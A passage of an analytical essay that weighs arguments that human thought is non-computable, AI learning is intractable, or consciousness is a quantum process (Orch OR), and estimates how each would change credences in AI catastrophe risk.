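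Fast progress can use up warning time even without a sudden jump. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. If late detection leaves developers with one round instead of two on the path of fast progress, the conditional risk on that path doubles to 10% and the total risk rises from 5.4% to 8.4%. Doubling the credence in a sudden jump, from 10% to 20%, would raise the total only to 7%.

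## Thought that no computer could reproduce

The theory that human thought is non-computable appears to lower the estimate of AI risk, whereas a sudden jump in capability would raise it. If no program can match a human mind, AI may never be able to overpower humanity.

A problem is *non-computable* if no program can solve it, however fast the computer and however large its memory. Alan Turing gave the best-known example, the *halting problem*, in 1936. The problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program isn't enough to decide this, because a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow.

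Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If H's answer is "it stops", D runs forever, and if H's answer is "it runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H answers, so H is wrong about D, and no program can be right in every case.

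Turing's result rules out a single method for telling whether any given program will stop, but the question can still be answered for particular programs. For example, a short program can search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and stop if it finds one. Nobody knew whether that program would stop until November 2026, when a mathematician working with AI proved the hypothesis and so showed that the program would run forever. No one has shown that humans have a method that works for every program either.

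### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A *formal system* is a list of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer can check every step of a proof. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system S with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. He constructed a sentence G(S) that amounts to "G(S) has no proof in S". If S had a proof of G(S), S could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G(S). S would then be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, G(S) has no proof in S and is therefore true.

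In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961) wrote, "Goedel's theorem seems to me to prove that Mechanism is false," where mechanism is the view that minds can be explained as machines. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic follows fixed rules, so its output matches the theorems of some formal system S. Lucas argued that the machine can't produce the system's Gödel sentence, G(S), but a human who understands Gödel's proof can see that G(S) is true, so the human is not that machine. Adding G(S) to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because it creates a new system with a new Gödel sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that even a machine with a rule for generating infinitely many Gödel sentences has a further one that is not on its list.

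The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and published a new version in 1994, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that whatever she proves is true. On this supposition, F is therefore sound too.
3. Let F′ be F plus the statement that she is F. F′ is also sound, so she can see that its Gödel sentence, G(F′), is true.
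4. Whatever she can work out on the supposition that she is F, F′ can prove. F′ can therefore prove G(F′).
5. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′). This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures her reasoning.

Penrose also inferred that the brain must use some non-computable physical process, which he looked for in quantum mechanics. In a 2024 FQxI talk, *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he was still defending the idea that consciousness goes beyond computable physics.

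### Why most logicians are unconvinced

According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), most philosophers and logicians do not find these arguments fully convincing, though they disagree about where the arguments go wrong. The argument needs several premises and critics have attacked most of them, so this disagreement helps Lucas and Penrose less than it may seem.

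The most common objection concerns consistency. Gödel's proof shows that *if* S is consistent, G(S) is true, and S can prove this conditional statement too. To do better than S, a human must know that S is consistent. That is easy enough for simple systems, but if S is a complete description of her own reasoning, she must know that she is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so a person who is a machine could not prove hers. Lucas replied that people can establish consistency by other means, as Gerhard Gentzen did for elementary arithmetic by using assumptions from outside it. But those assumptions must be consistent too, and it is unclear how people could use assumptions from outside all of their own reasoning.

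People may also be inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem places no limit on a system that sometimes makes false statements. Turing himself recognised this objection, according to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022). In 1879, for example, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people correct contradictions when they notice them. But a program can also find and correct its mistakes, and in some systems of logic a contradiction does not imply every statement.

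Penrose answered by distinguishing ordinary mistakes from "unassailable" truths, which mathematicians would stand by after any amount of checking. Only these truths need to come from a sound system. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found unassailability too vague, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that a belief is unassailable. Kempe's readers presumably thought that his proof was. The philosopher David Chalmers made a deeper objection to step 2. He argued that assuming we know ourselves to be sound leads to a contradiction on its own. If he is right, the contradiction in step 5 gives no reason to reject the assumption in step 1.

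The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that a person may be a machine too complicated for her to describe. She could then not write down her own Gödel sentence or see that it was true. Penrose's broad conclusion in his 1994 book was that mathematicians do not use a procedure they can know to be sound. Benacerraf could accept that, but Penrose thought an unknowable procedure implausible. According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), he held that the procedures available to mathematicians should all be knowable, since mathematicians believe they are doing what they think they are doing. This is weak support for such a large conclusion, because people constantly follow rules they cannot state, such as the grammar of their native language.

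C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but this hardly shows that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* notes that Penrose's argument uses an algorithm to turn a description of a machine into a Gödel sentence, even though the argument is meant to show that no algorithm can do what the mathematician does.

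Gödel was more cautious than either Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. He probably favoured the first option but did not claim that his theorem established it. The second is entirely possible, so a credence of a few percent in non-computable thought is generous if it rests on the Gödelian argument alone.

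### Could the obstacle be learning?

Someone can accept that thought is computation and still deny that anyone could build a machine that thinks like a human. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that the task is *intractable* because finding a program with human-like cognition, even if one exists, would take an astronomical amount of time or data.

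Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and access to every possible method of machine learning. She has to find a program of limited size that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. To show that no fast method can do this reliably, the researchers relate her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples of inputs and outputs, and is guaranteed that either some small, efficient program predicts every output or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. The solver must decide which is true.

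If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. The program's success or failure would show whether a good program exists. But earlier work had shown that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as thousands of problems that nearly all computer scientists believe have no fast method. So a fast learning method can't exist either.

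*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this proof. Perfect-vs-Chance is hard because the samples can follow almost any pattern, including one designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic code. Human behaviour is far more regular. People mostly speak grammatically, and chess players make legal moves. The theorem shows that no method can learn *every* pattern quickly, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard patterns.

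Guerzhoy adds that if the proof worked, it would also show that a computer can't learn to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, or even to tell bright images from dark ones. Computers do both. Language models also predict the next word of human text far better than chance, although van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex.

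A better proof might exist, because people can follow complicated algorithms, and some of their behaviour might therefore be as hard to learn as a cipher. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, and notes that they usually write down the intermediate steps, which makes the pattern easier to learn. His objection removes the support that the theorem was supposed to give, but he does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible.

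### Complex systems and chaos

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith give a different argument that no computer can have human-level intelligence. They regard human intelligence as a capacity of a complex system, the brain and body in their surroundings. Such a system depends on context, keeps changing its own parts and how they interact, and never settles into a stable statistical pattern. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no mathematical model can adequately predict a system like this, and that computers can run only mathematical models.

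The weak point is the inference that we can't build a mind because we can't predict one. Evolution produced human intelligence without a model of it, and engineers built aeroplanes without modelling birds. A weather simulation can't forecast next spring's storms, but it can generate realistic ones. In the same way, a program might reason or converse as well as a person without predicting what any particular person would say. Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case about reliability, because a system trained on past data may fail badly when the world changes.

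A related argument, popular again in 2026, is that the brain is analogue and chaotic while computers are digital. *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* (Highfield, 2026) describes work by Peter Coveney and colleagues on the generalised Bernoulli map, which repeatedly multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by a constant greater than 1 and keeps only the part after the decimal point.

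If the constant is 2, each step of the map doubles the number, which moves its binary digits one place to the left, and then deletes any digit that crosses the binary point. A standard 32-bit number holds 24 significant binary digits, so a typical starting number becomes exactly zero after about 24 steps and stays there. Using a 64-bit number only delays reaching zero until about step 53. In the true map, almost every starting number jumps around forever. With most other constants, the computer's results look plausible but can still contain significant errors.

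This is a limit on computers that use a fixed number of digits, but it doesn't show that they can't reproduce thought. A program can use more digits as it runs and stay accurate for any chosen number of steps. Alternatively, it can add a random digit to the end of the number at each step, which prevents the collapse and gives the sequence the right statistics. Brains are noisy too, so two copies of the same brain would soon diverge, and human thought can't depend on reproducing one exact sequence of states.

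Highfield is mainly concerned with consciousness. He concludes that a digital copy of a living brain may lack consciousness if consciousness depends on the brain's exact dynamics. The philosopher Olkowski, in *The brain is not a computer*, argues that consciousness arises in the brainstem and depends on emotion and body chemistry, which cannot be reduced to binary logic. Even if both are right, an unconscious system might still be extremely capable.

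### AI mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a natural test of these theories, since Lucas and Penrose took their main example from it. In May 2026, AI disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years. Erdős thought that as points are added to a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In September, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Hundreds of further solutions followed in October, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

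According to Anthropic, its AI model Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis earlier in the year, but had found a related result in the process. Scientific American wrote at the time, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude.

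The proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that several independent checking programs had accepted the proof by the next day. The checks also confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and doesn't exploit a loophole in the software.

All of this is consistent with Lucas's theory. He claimed only that for each machine there is at least one truth that a human can see and the machine cannot prove. A Lean proof is a finite string of symbols, so a program that tried every string in turn would eventually find it. Gödel's theorem concerns statements that have no proof in the system, and the Riemann hypothesis turned out not to be one of them.

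Penrose's wider claim, that mathematical understanding is itself non-computational, is more open to challenge. If mathematicians need such understanding to find deep proofs, programs should have remained good at calculation and poor at discovery. The results of 2026 count against this prediction, though how strongly depends partly on who had the ideas. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, first in a simpler setting and then in one where he thought two ideas could be combined, and said that a crucial suggestion near the end came from Claude. A defender of Penrose could say that Alpöge supplied the understanding, but this defence is harder to make for the year's results as a whole.

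Van Rooij and colleagues made the bolder prediction that any AI built within the next few decades or so was astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind or even one coherent capacity of it, such as reasoning or problem-solving. They also predicted that performance could not scale up to problems of real-world complexity. The proofs of 2026 fit badly with that prediction, but they don't refute their theorem, because finding proofs is a different task from imitating a person, and an AI might do it in a way that no human would.

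Landgrebe and Smith can point out that formal mathematics, like chess, is a closed world with fixed rules, where they expect computers to do well. No prediction about mathematics follows from the argument from chaos.

### An update, and the cost of a narrower claim

Evidence can affect two versions of the theory differently. On the strong version, no program can do mathematics that requires deep insight. On the narrow version, human minds can do something that no program can, but this makes no difference to which theorems a program proves. As an invented example, suppose that at the start of 2026 an analyst gave 3% credence to the strong version and 2% to the narrow one. Suppose the year's results had a 20% chance of happening if either thought is computable or the narrow version is true, but only a 2% chance if the strong version is true. The 2% allows for the possibility that the results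 came from human help or from brute search rather than insight.

| Theory | Credence before | Chance of the 2026 results | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-computable, strong version | 3% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Non-computable, narrow version | 2% | 20% | 2.1% |
| Thought is computable | 95% | 20% | 97.6% |

The likelihood ratio for the strong version is 2% divided by 20%, or 0.1, so credence in it falls to about a tenth of its earlier value. Credence in the narrow version rises very slightly, and total credence in non-computable thought falls from 5% to 2.4%. If the analyst thinks that Alpöge and other mathematicians supplied most of the insight, and so gives the results a 10% chance of occurring if the strong version is true, credence in the strong version falls only to 1.5%.

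Defenders can retreat from the strong version to the narrow one. De Toffoli and Duede, who are not defending Penrose, give a current example of how such a criterion can shift. They propose that a proof should be something that humans can share and understand, and by this definition AI has not proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their complaint has substance, because understanding is a large part of why people do mathematics. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean organisations declared "full confidence" in the result, but that mathematicians cannot yet read the proof.

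But finding a proof is different from being able to follow it, and people can follow some of the proofs that AI has found. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that in October, experts worked through an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis.

Writers can also change the claim by accident. A writer in The Hinternet who argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible first defined it as the ability to do any *intellectual* task that a human can, and later admitted to having argued as if the definition covered any task at all. Van Rooij and colleagues protect their theory in another way, writing that if an AI seems very human-like, "you are not testing it critically enough". Strict tests are a good idea, but if every success counts as a failure of testing, no success can count against the theory.

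Narrowing a theory is legitimate, and Lucas's claim was narrow from the start. But the narrow version does not gain the credence that the strong version loses just because defenders have switched to it. In the table, the narrow version had 2% before the evidence came in and has hardly more afterwards. An analyst who kept the full 5% after defenders narrowed the theory would be ignoring the evidence.

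Each time defenders concede that a program can do something after all, they also lose a reason to think that AI is harmless. If the only thing a machine can't do is see the truth of its own Gödel sentence, the theory has almost no bearing on whether the machine could break into a power grid.

### Harm without the missing ability

Non-computable thought would imply a conditional risk of zero only if a machine had to equal a human mind to threaten humanity. The earlier example of a theory that implies no risk set the conditional risk to zero. With a consensus risk of 10% and a credence of 5% in the theory, this lowered the total risk to 9.5%.

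The conclusion doesn't follow, because an AI system could cause harm without matching the whole human mind. A virus can cause a pandemic without thinking. An AI system that found weaknesses in software, designed pathogens or persuaded people to act against their interests could do enormous damage, even if it lacked consciousness, humour and mathematical insight. One sceptic, commenting on *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, wrote that whether AI can match the full range of human thought is "to a large extent orthogonal" to when it will be able to destroy us.

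In theory, the gap between minds and machines need not appear in anything a person actually does. The philosopher David Boyer pointed out that everything a human says or writes in a lifetime is finite, so some program could produce exactly the same output. Lucas replied that the issue is what a mind *could* do without the limits of a human life. This is fair as a claim about the mind's nature, but catastrophes come from what systems actually do in a limited time.

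The corrected estimate depends on which routes to catastrophe the theory rules out. Suppose 4 points of the 10% consensus risk come from AI that would need the ability the theory says computers can't have, for instance to outthink human experts in every field, and the other 6 points come from systems that wouldn't need it. If the theory is true, the risk is then 6%. With a credence of 5% in the theory, the total risk is $0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.06$, or 9.8%. This is a reduction of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 in the earlier estimate, which assumed no risk if the theory is true.

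The 2026 results further reduce the theory's effect on the risk estimate. The strong version now has a credence of 0.3% and a conditional risk of 6%. The narrow version rules out no route to catastrophe, so its conditional risk is 10%, the same as under the consensus. The total risk is about 9.99%.

Even a theory that seems reassuring could imply a higher risk if it is true. Van Rooij and colleagues hold that AI systems will go wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they appear. If that is right and people rely on such systems to run hospitals or weapons, accidents become more likely. If this added 5 percentage points to the remaining 6, the conditional risk would be 11%, slightly above the consensus.

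Wrongly setting the conditional risk to zero matters most to pessimists. The earlier pessimist, who started from a risk of 99.9%, got a 5.1% chance of safety by giving 5% credence to a theory that removes all risk. If the risk under the theory is 60% instead, the chance of safety is only about 2.1%. If credence in the strong version is also lowered to 0.3%, the chance of safety is about 0.2%.

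## Consciousness as a quantum process

Penrose's search for a non-computable process in the brain led him to a theory of consciousness called *orchestrated objective reduction* (Orch OR), which he developed with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. On this theory, consciousness arises when quantum states collapse inside neurons, so an AI system running on ordinary chips would not be conscious, however intelligent it became.

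In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a *superposition*, a combination of two or more positions. The superposition is *coherent* as long as its parts can interfere with one another. When someone measures the particle, they find it in only one place, and physicists call this change *collapse*. The standard theory gives the odds of each result but doesn't explain what causes collapse or establish whether it is a real physical event.

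### A chain of four claims

Orch OR combines four claims:

1. **Gravity:** Gravity makes superpositions collapse by themselves, and faster the more mass they involve.
2. **Coherence:** Microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that stiffen cells and serve as tracks for transport inside them, stay coherent long enough for this to happen in the brain.
3. **Experience:** When the brain organises such collapses in the right way, each one produces a moment of experience.
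4. **Non-computability:** No algorithm could reproduce the outcome of these collapses.

The gravity claim comes with a formula. Suppose an object is in a superposition of two places, and $\delta\rho$ is the difference between the two corresponding distributions of mass. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, write the gravitational self-energy of this difference, and the time until collapse, as

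$$E = \frac{G}{2}\iint \frac{\delta\rho(\mathbf r)\,\delta\rho(\mathbf r')}{|\mathbf r-\mathbf r'|}\,d^3r\,d^3r', \qquad \tau \approx \frac{\hbar}{E},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. An electron has so little mass that its superpositions would last practically forever, while a cat's would end at once.

Penrose and Hameroff originally set $\tau$ at 25 milliseconds, to match the brain waves of 40 cycles per second that accompany consciousness. $E$ is then about $4 \times 10^{-33}$ joules, roughly a trillionth of the heat energy of a single molecule at body temperature. They calculated that reaching this value of $E$ takes about 20 billion molecules of tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules, spread over some 20,000 neurons. All of these molecules would have to stay in one shared superposition for the full 25 milliseconds.

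The credence in the whole theory is the product of the credences in its parts, each on the assumption that the earlier parts are true:

$$P(\text{Orch OR}) = P(1)\,P(2\mid 1)\,P(3\mid 1,2)\,P(4\mid 1,2,3).$$

Someone who gives each of the four claims a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should have a credence of $0.5^4$, or 6.25%, in the theory. To reach even 5%, the four credences must average at least about 47%. If any one of them is 2%, credence in the theory can't exceed 2%.

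This kind of multiplication can also give a theory too low a probability if the analyst judges each claim in isolation. If physicists found large, long-lived quantum states in microtubules, it would be surprising for the brain to make no use of them, so the claim about experience would deserve more credence than it does now.

### How long microtubules stay coherent

In a warm brain, ions and water molecules constantly collide with their surroundings, and each collision carries away information about where things are. This process, called *decoherence*, destroys a superposition for all practical purposes. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) calculates how quickly it happens. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing has about a million sodium ions both inside and outside its membrane, and it stays coherent for around $10^{-20}$ seconds. For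 electrical excitations in microtubules, the figure is $10^{-13}$ seconds. The brain processes that matter for thought take between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-1}$ seconds, at least ten billion times longer.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that Tegmark had tested a different theory. Tegmark assumed that the two positions in the superposition were at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule. Orch OR requires atomic nuclei to shift only by about their own width, about ten million times less. With this correction and a different treatment of electric charge, they calculated that coherence would last $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ seconds. They also pointed out that under Tegmark's formula, coherence would last longer in warmer surroundings, the opposite of what physicists observe.

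The correction to the distance is fair, because a test should address the theory people hold. But the corrected time was still shorter than the 25 milliseconds the theory originally required. Hagan and colleagues reached $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ seconds only by assuming that ordered water and a protein gel shield the microtubules, and nobody has shown that this happens in neurons. The 2025 review *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* still cites an estimate of 1 to 100 femtoseconds ($10^{-15}$ to $10^{-13}$ seconds).

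Defenders have also reduced the time the theory requires. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) explains that since 2014 Penrose and Hameroff have allowed collapse after only $10^{-7}$ seconds, with many rapid collapses combining into slower rhythms, as two nearly identical musical notes produce a slow beat. But since $\tau$ is $\hbar/E$, a shorter time requires a larger energy and therefore more tubulin. At $10^{-7}$ seconds, about $10^{15}$ tubulins must take part, a ten-thousandth of the brain's total. At Tegmark's $10^{-13}$ seconds, the number would be around $10^{21}$, a hundred times as many as the brain contains. Orch OR therefore can't be true if Tegmark's figure is even roughly right.

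In *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, Dewan (2026) questions another of Tegmark's assumptions, that each disturbance from the surroundings is independent of the last. If disturbances stay correlated for a time $\tau_c$, coherence lasts about $\sqrt{\tau_T\,\tau_c}$, where $\tau_T$ is Tegmark's figure. Dewan concludes that theory alone can't exclude quantum effects in microtubules. But the formula adds little support for Orch OR. Correlations in water last at most about $10^{-13}$ seconds. Even if those around a microtubule lasted ten thousand times longer, coherence would increase only to $10^{-11}$ seconds. Reaching $10^{-7}$ seconds would require correlations lasting a tenth of a second.

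All of these figures come from calculations. Until someone measures the coherence time of the state that Orch OR describes, a credence of about 3% in the coherence claim seems reasonable, and that already includes a large allowance for errors in the physics.

### The search for radiation from collapse

The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi independently arrived at the same formula for the collapse time as Penrose. He also gave a detailed account of how collapse happens, in which random jolts constantly push particles around. Charged particles emit radiation when they are jolted, and physicists can look for that radiation with a sensitive detector.

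*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the mountain blocks nearly all cosmic rays. The detector was a germanium crystal eight centimetres across, surrounded by layers of copper and lead. It recorded 576 events in the relevant range of energies in about 62 days, while a simulation of ordinary radioactivity predicted 506.

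The amount of radiation that Diósi's account predicts depends on a length $R_0$, which measures how blurred the mass of each nucleus is. A sharper nucleus has a larger self-energy, so it collapses faster and radiates more. For this experiment, the predicted number of extra events was $1.8 \times 10^{-29}\ \text{m}^3 / R_0^3$. Penrose had suggested setting $R_0$ to the actual spread of a nucleus's position, which is about $5 \times 10^{-12}$ metres in cold germanium and gives about 144,000 events. The data allowed only a hundred or so, so $R_0$ had to be at least $5.4 \times 10^{-11}$ metres, about eleven times Penrose's value.

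In October 2026 Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and other members of the original team, explained that the experiment had excluded a combination of Diósi's random jolts and Penrose's value for $R_0$. Many people had wrongly taken it as a refutation of the whole idea that gravity causes collapse. The experiment did not test the formula $\hbar/E$, because Penrose never gave a detailed account of how collapse happens, and his argument on its own predicts no radiation. Newer searches have greatly strengthened the case against the excluded combination. XENONnT, a dark-matter detector, has raised the lower limit on $R_0$ to $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ metres, but it too tests only Diósi's kind of collapse.

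In *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, the philosopher McQueen (2023) argues that Penrose and Hameroff never held the version of the theory that the experiment refuted. Penrose thinks that collapse works retroactively, so that the particle turns out to have been in roughly one place all along and nothing jolts it. McQueen admits that this idea still lacks exact mathematics. That makes it hard to give the idea much credit, though McQueen thinks it reasonable to wait for better concepts, since the models with exact equations have difficulties of their own.

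The result nearly rules out Orch OR when it is combined with Diósi's collapse. Penrose and Hameroff calculated with nuclei about $2.5 \times 10^{-15}$ metres in radius. If the mass is blurred over a much larger $R_0$, the energy of such a small shift is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of $R_0$, so the Gran Sasso limit makes it about $10^{13}$ times smaller. The brain would need correspondingly more tubulin for collapse to happen on time. According to McQueen, the physicists themselves put the number at $4 \times 10^{23}$ tubulins, about 40,000 times as many as a brain contains.

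A defender could try to recover the lost energy by letting whole proteins shift, say by a tenth of their radius. But that distance is about a hundred thousand times the width of a nucleus, and in Hagan and colleagues' formula the coherence time is inversely proportional to the distance, so their $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ seconds would become $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-9}$ seconds.

The absence of radiation was practically certain if gravity doesn't cause collapse, but if gravity does, it was likely only under versions without Diósi's jolts. Suppose that, before the experiment, an analyst assigned 40% of their credence in Orch OR to versions that predict detectable radiation. The result then had a 60% chance if Orch OR is true, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6. The ratio is closer to 1 for someone who knew that physicists had already criticised the excluded version in 1990 for predicting too much radiation.

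### Light in microtubules

Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and glows. In experiments published in 2024, which Ma and Wang review, Babcock and colleagues found signs of *superradiance* in microtubules at room temperature. In superradiance, many molecules share the energy of absorbed light and release it together, faster than they could separately. The effect became stronger as tubulin joined into larger structures.

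A year earlier, Kalra and colleagues had measured how far such energy travels along a microtubule. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives the distance as 6.6 nanometres normally, 5.8 with the anaesthetic isoflurane and 5.6 with another anaesthetic, etomidate. Defenders of Orch OR count both experiments as confirmation because they had predicted that microtubules would show quantum effects and that anaesthetics would weaken them.

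Yet these results would be fairly likely even if Orch OR were false. Tryptophan sits in a regular pattern in microtubules, and regular arrays of light-absorbing molecules often share energy, as those in plants do during photosynthesis. Kalra's team attributed the anaesthetics' effect to a change in the tryptophan's electrical surroundings, which requires no connection with consciousness. The experiments also involved electrons excited by ultraviolet light, whereas Orch OR is about superpositions of mass. If the results had a 90% chance of occurring under Orch OR and a 60% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5.

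*Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, published in October 2026, proposes a more demanding test of whether anaesthetics at clinical concentrations weaken superradiance reversibly and in proportion to the dose. If the size of the effect also matched the strength of many different anaesthetics, and similar molecules that leave people awake didn't produce it, an ordinary explanation would be much less likely.

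### The rats that took longer to fall unconscious

If anaesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, they should be less effective after a drug that stabilises microtubules. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight male rats. They gave each rat isoflurane in several sessions before and after an injection of the cancer drug epothilone B, and timed how long the rat took to lose its *righting reflex*. They counted the reflex as lost when the rat lay on its back for 30 seconds without getting all four paws on the ground.

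After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average, and seven of the eight had a longer average time. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.0016$). The people timing the rats did not know when a rat had received the drug, which protects against their expectations biasing the measurements.

The main weakness is that the sessions with the drug always came after those without it, and no drug-free group followed the same schedule at the same time. Rats can become tolerant to isoflurane, and Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could account for at most 40 of the 69 seconds. But in four other rats that never received the drug, the time also rose by 69 seconds between the early and late sessions, although this took about 70 days, compared with 22 at most for the drugged rats. When these four resumed after a break, their times rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate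 as in the drugged rats after their injection. With so few animals, the effect of the drug could be much smaller than it appears.

Even a solid effect would show only that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia. Microtubules carry materials that neurons need to signal to one another, so disturbing them could affect consciousness without any quantum process. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their result may be consistent with conventional theories, but argue that only the microtubule theories specifically predicted it. Suppose a delay like this had a 60% chance of appearing if Orch OR is true, and a 40% chance if it is false, since tolerance, chance or an ordinary effect of the drug could also produce it. The likelihood ratio is again 1.5.

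Evidence from other species is mixed. Ma and Wang report that a study in mice broadly repeated the result with different drugs, but call for larger, preregistered experiments in independent laboratories. Among breast cancer patients, those who had taken a microtubule-stabilising drug needed more opioid painkillers during surgery, but not significantly more anaesthetic.

Michael Wiest, who led the rat study, makes the broadest recent case for the theory in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025). The paper starts with the old puzzle of why the strength of anaesthetic gases closely follows how well they dissolve in olive oil. This pattern suggests a single target in the brain, and computer models of anaesthetics binding to tubulin reproduce it. Wiest also cites brain scans that some researchers interpret as signs of quantum entanglement, though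 another physicist has disputed that interpretation. Xenon isotopes with nuclear spin were weaker anaesthetics in mice than isotopes without it, which is perhaps the hardest finding to explain conventionally. If this result holds up, it would suggest that some quantum property affects anaesthesia, but it would support rival theories based on nuclear spin at least as much as Orch OR.

### The credence of the whole theory

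None of these experiments tests how a collapse could produce an experience. Ma and Wang find no rule in the theory that connects a particular collapse with a particular experience, such as seeing red. The best argument that collapses produce experience concerns the unity of consciousness. A person sees, hears and feels in a single experience, although separate groups of neurons handle each sense. Wiest argues that a shared quantum state would be unified in this way. This would explain why experience is unified, but not why there is any experience at all.

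The non-computability claim has even less support. The known laws of quantum mechanics are computable, so the claim depends on new physics that nobody has formulated. It also depends on an argument from Gödel's theorem, and most logicians reject that argument.

For example, an analyst might assign 10% to the gravity claim before the recent experiments, 3% to the coherence claim if gravity does cause collapse, and 20% to the experience claim if both are true. The product is 0.06%. If the experimental results are independent, the likelihood ratios for Gran Sasso (0.6), the optical experiments (1.5) and the rats (1.5) multiply to 1.35, which raises the credence only to about 0.08%. Also requiring the non-computability claim, at 50%, halves it to 0.04%.

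Someone who instead gives the coherence claim a 30% probability would end up with about 0.8% before accounting for the non-computability claim. To reach 5%, they would also have to be much more confident that gravity causes collapse or that collapse produces experience. The theory's defenders have found experiments that it passes, but most of these results would be nearly as likely if it were false.

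### What Orch OR would mean for AI

The conclusion that ordinary AI is not conscious follows from the other three claims, even without non-computability, because conventional chips don't organise large superpositions of mass and sustain them until gravity collapses them. According to Orch OR, unorganised collapses happen everywhere in matter, but they amount at most to isolated moments of something less than consciousness. A device that organised collapses as the brain supposedly does might be conscious, if engineers could build one.

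If AI systems can't be conscious, they presumably can't suffer, so the risk that people will mistreat them on a huge scale largely disappears. The risk that AI will cause a catastrophe barely changes, because a system can do harm without feeling anything. Even the non-computability claim would rule out only some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

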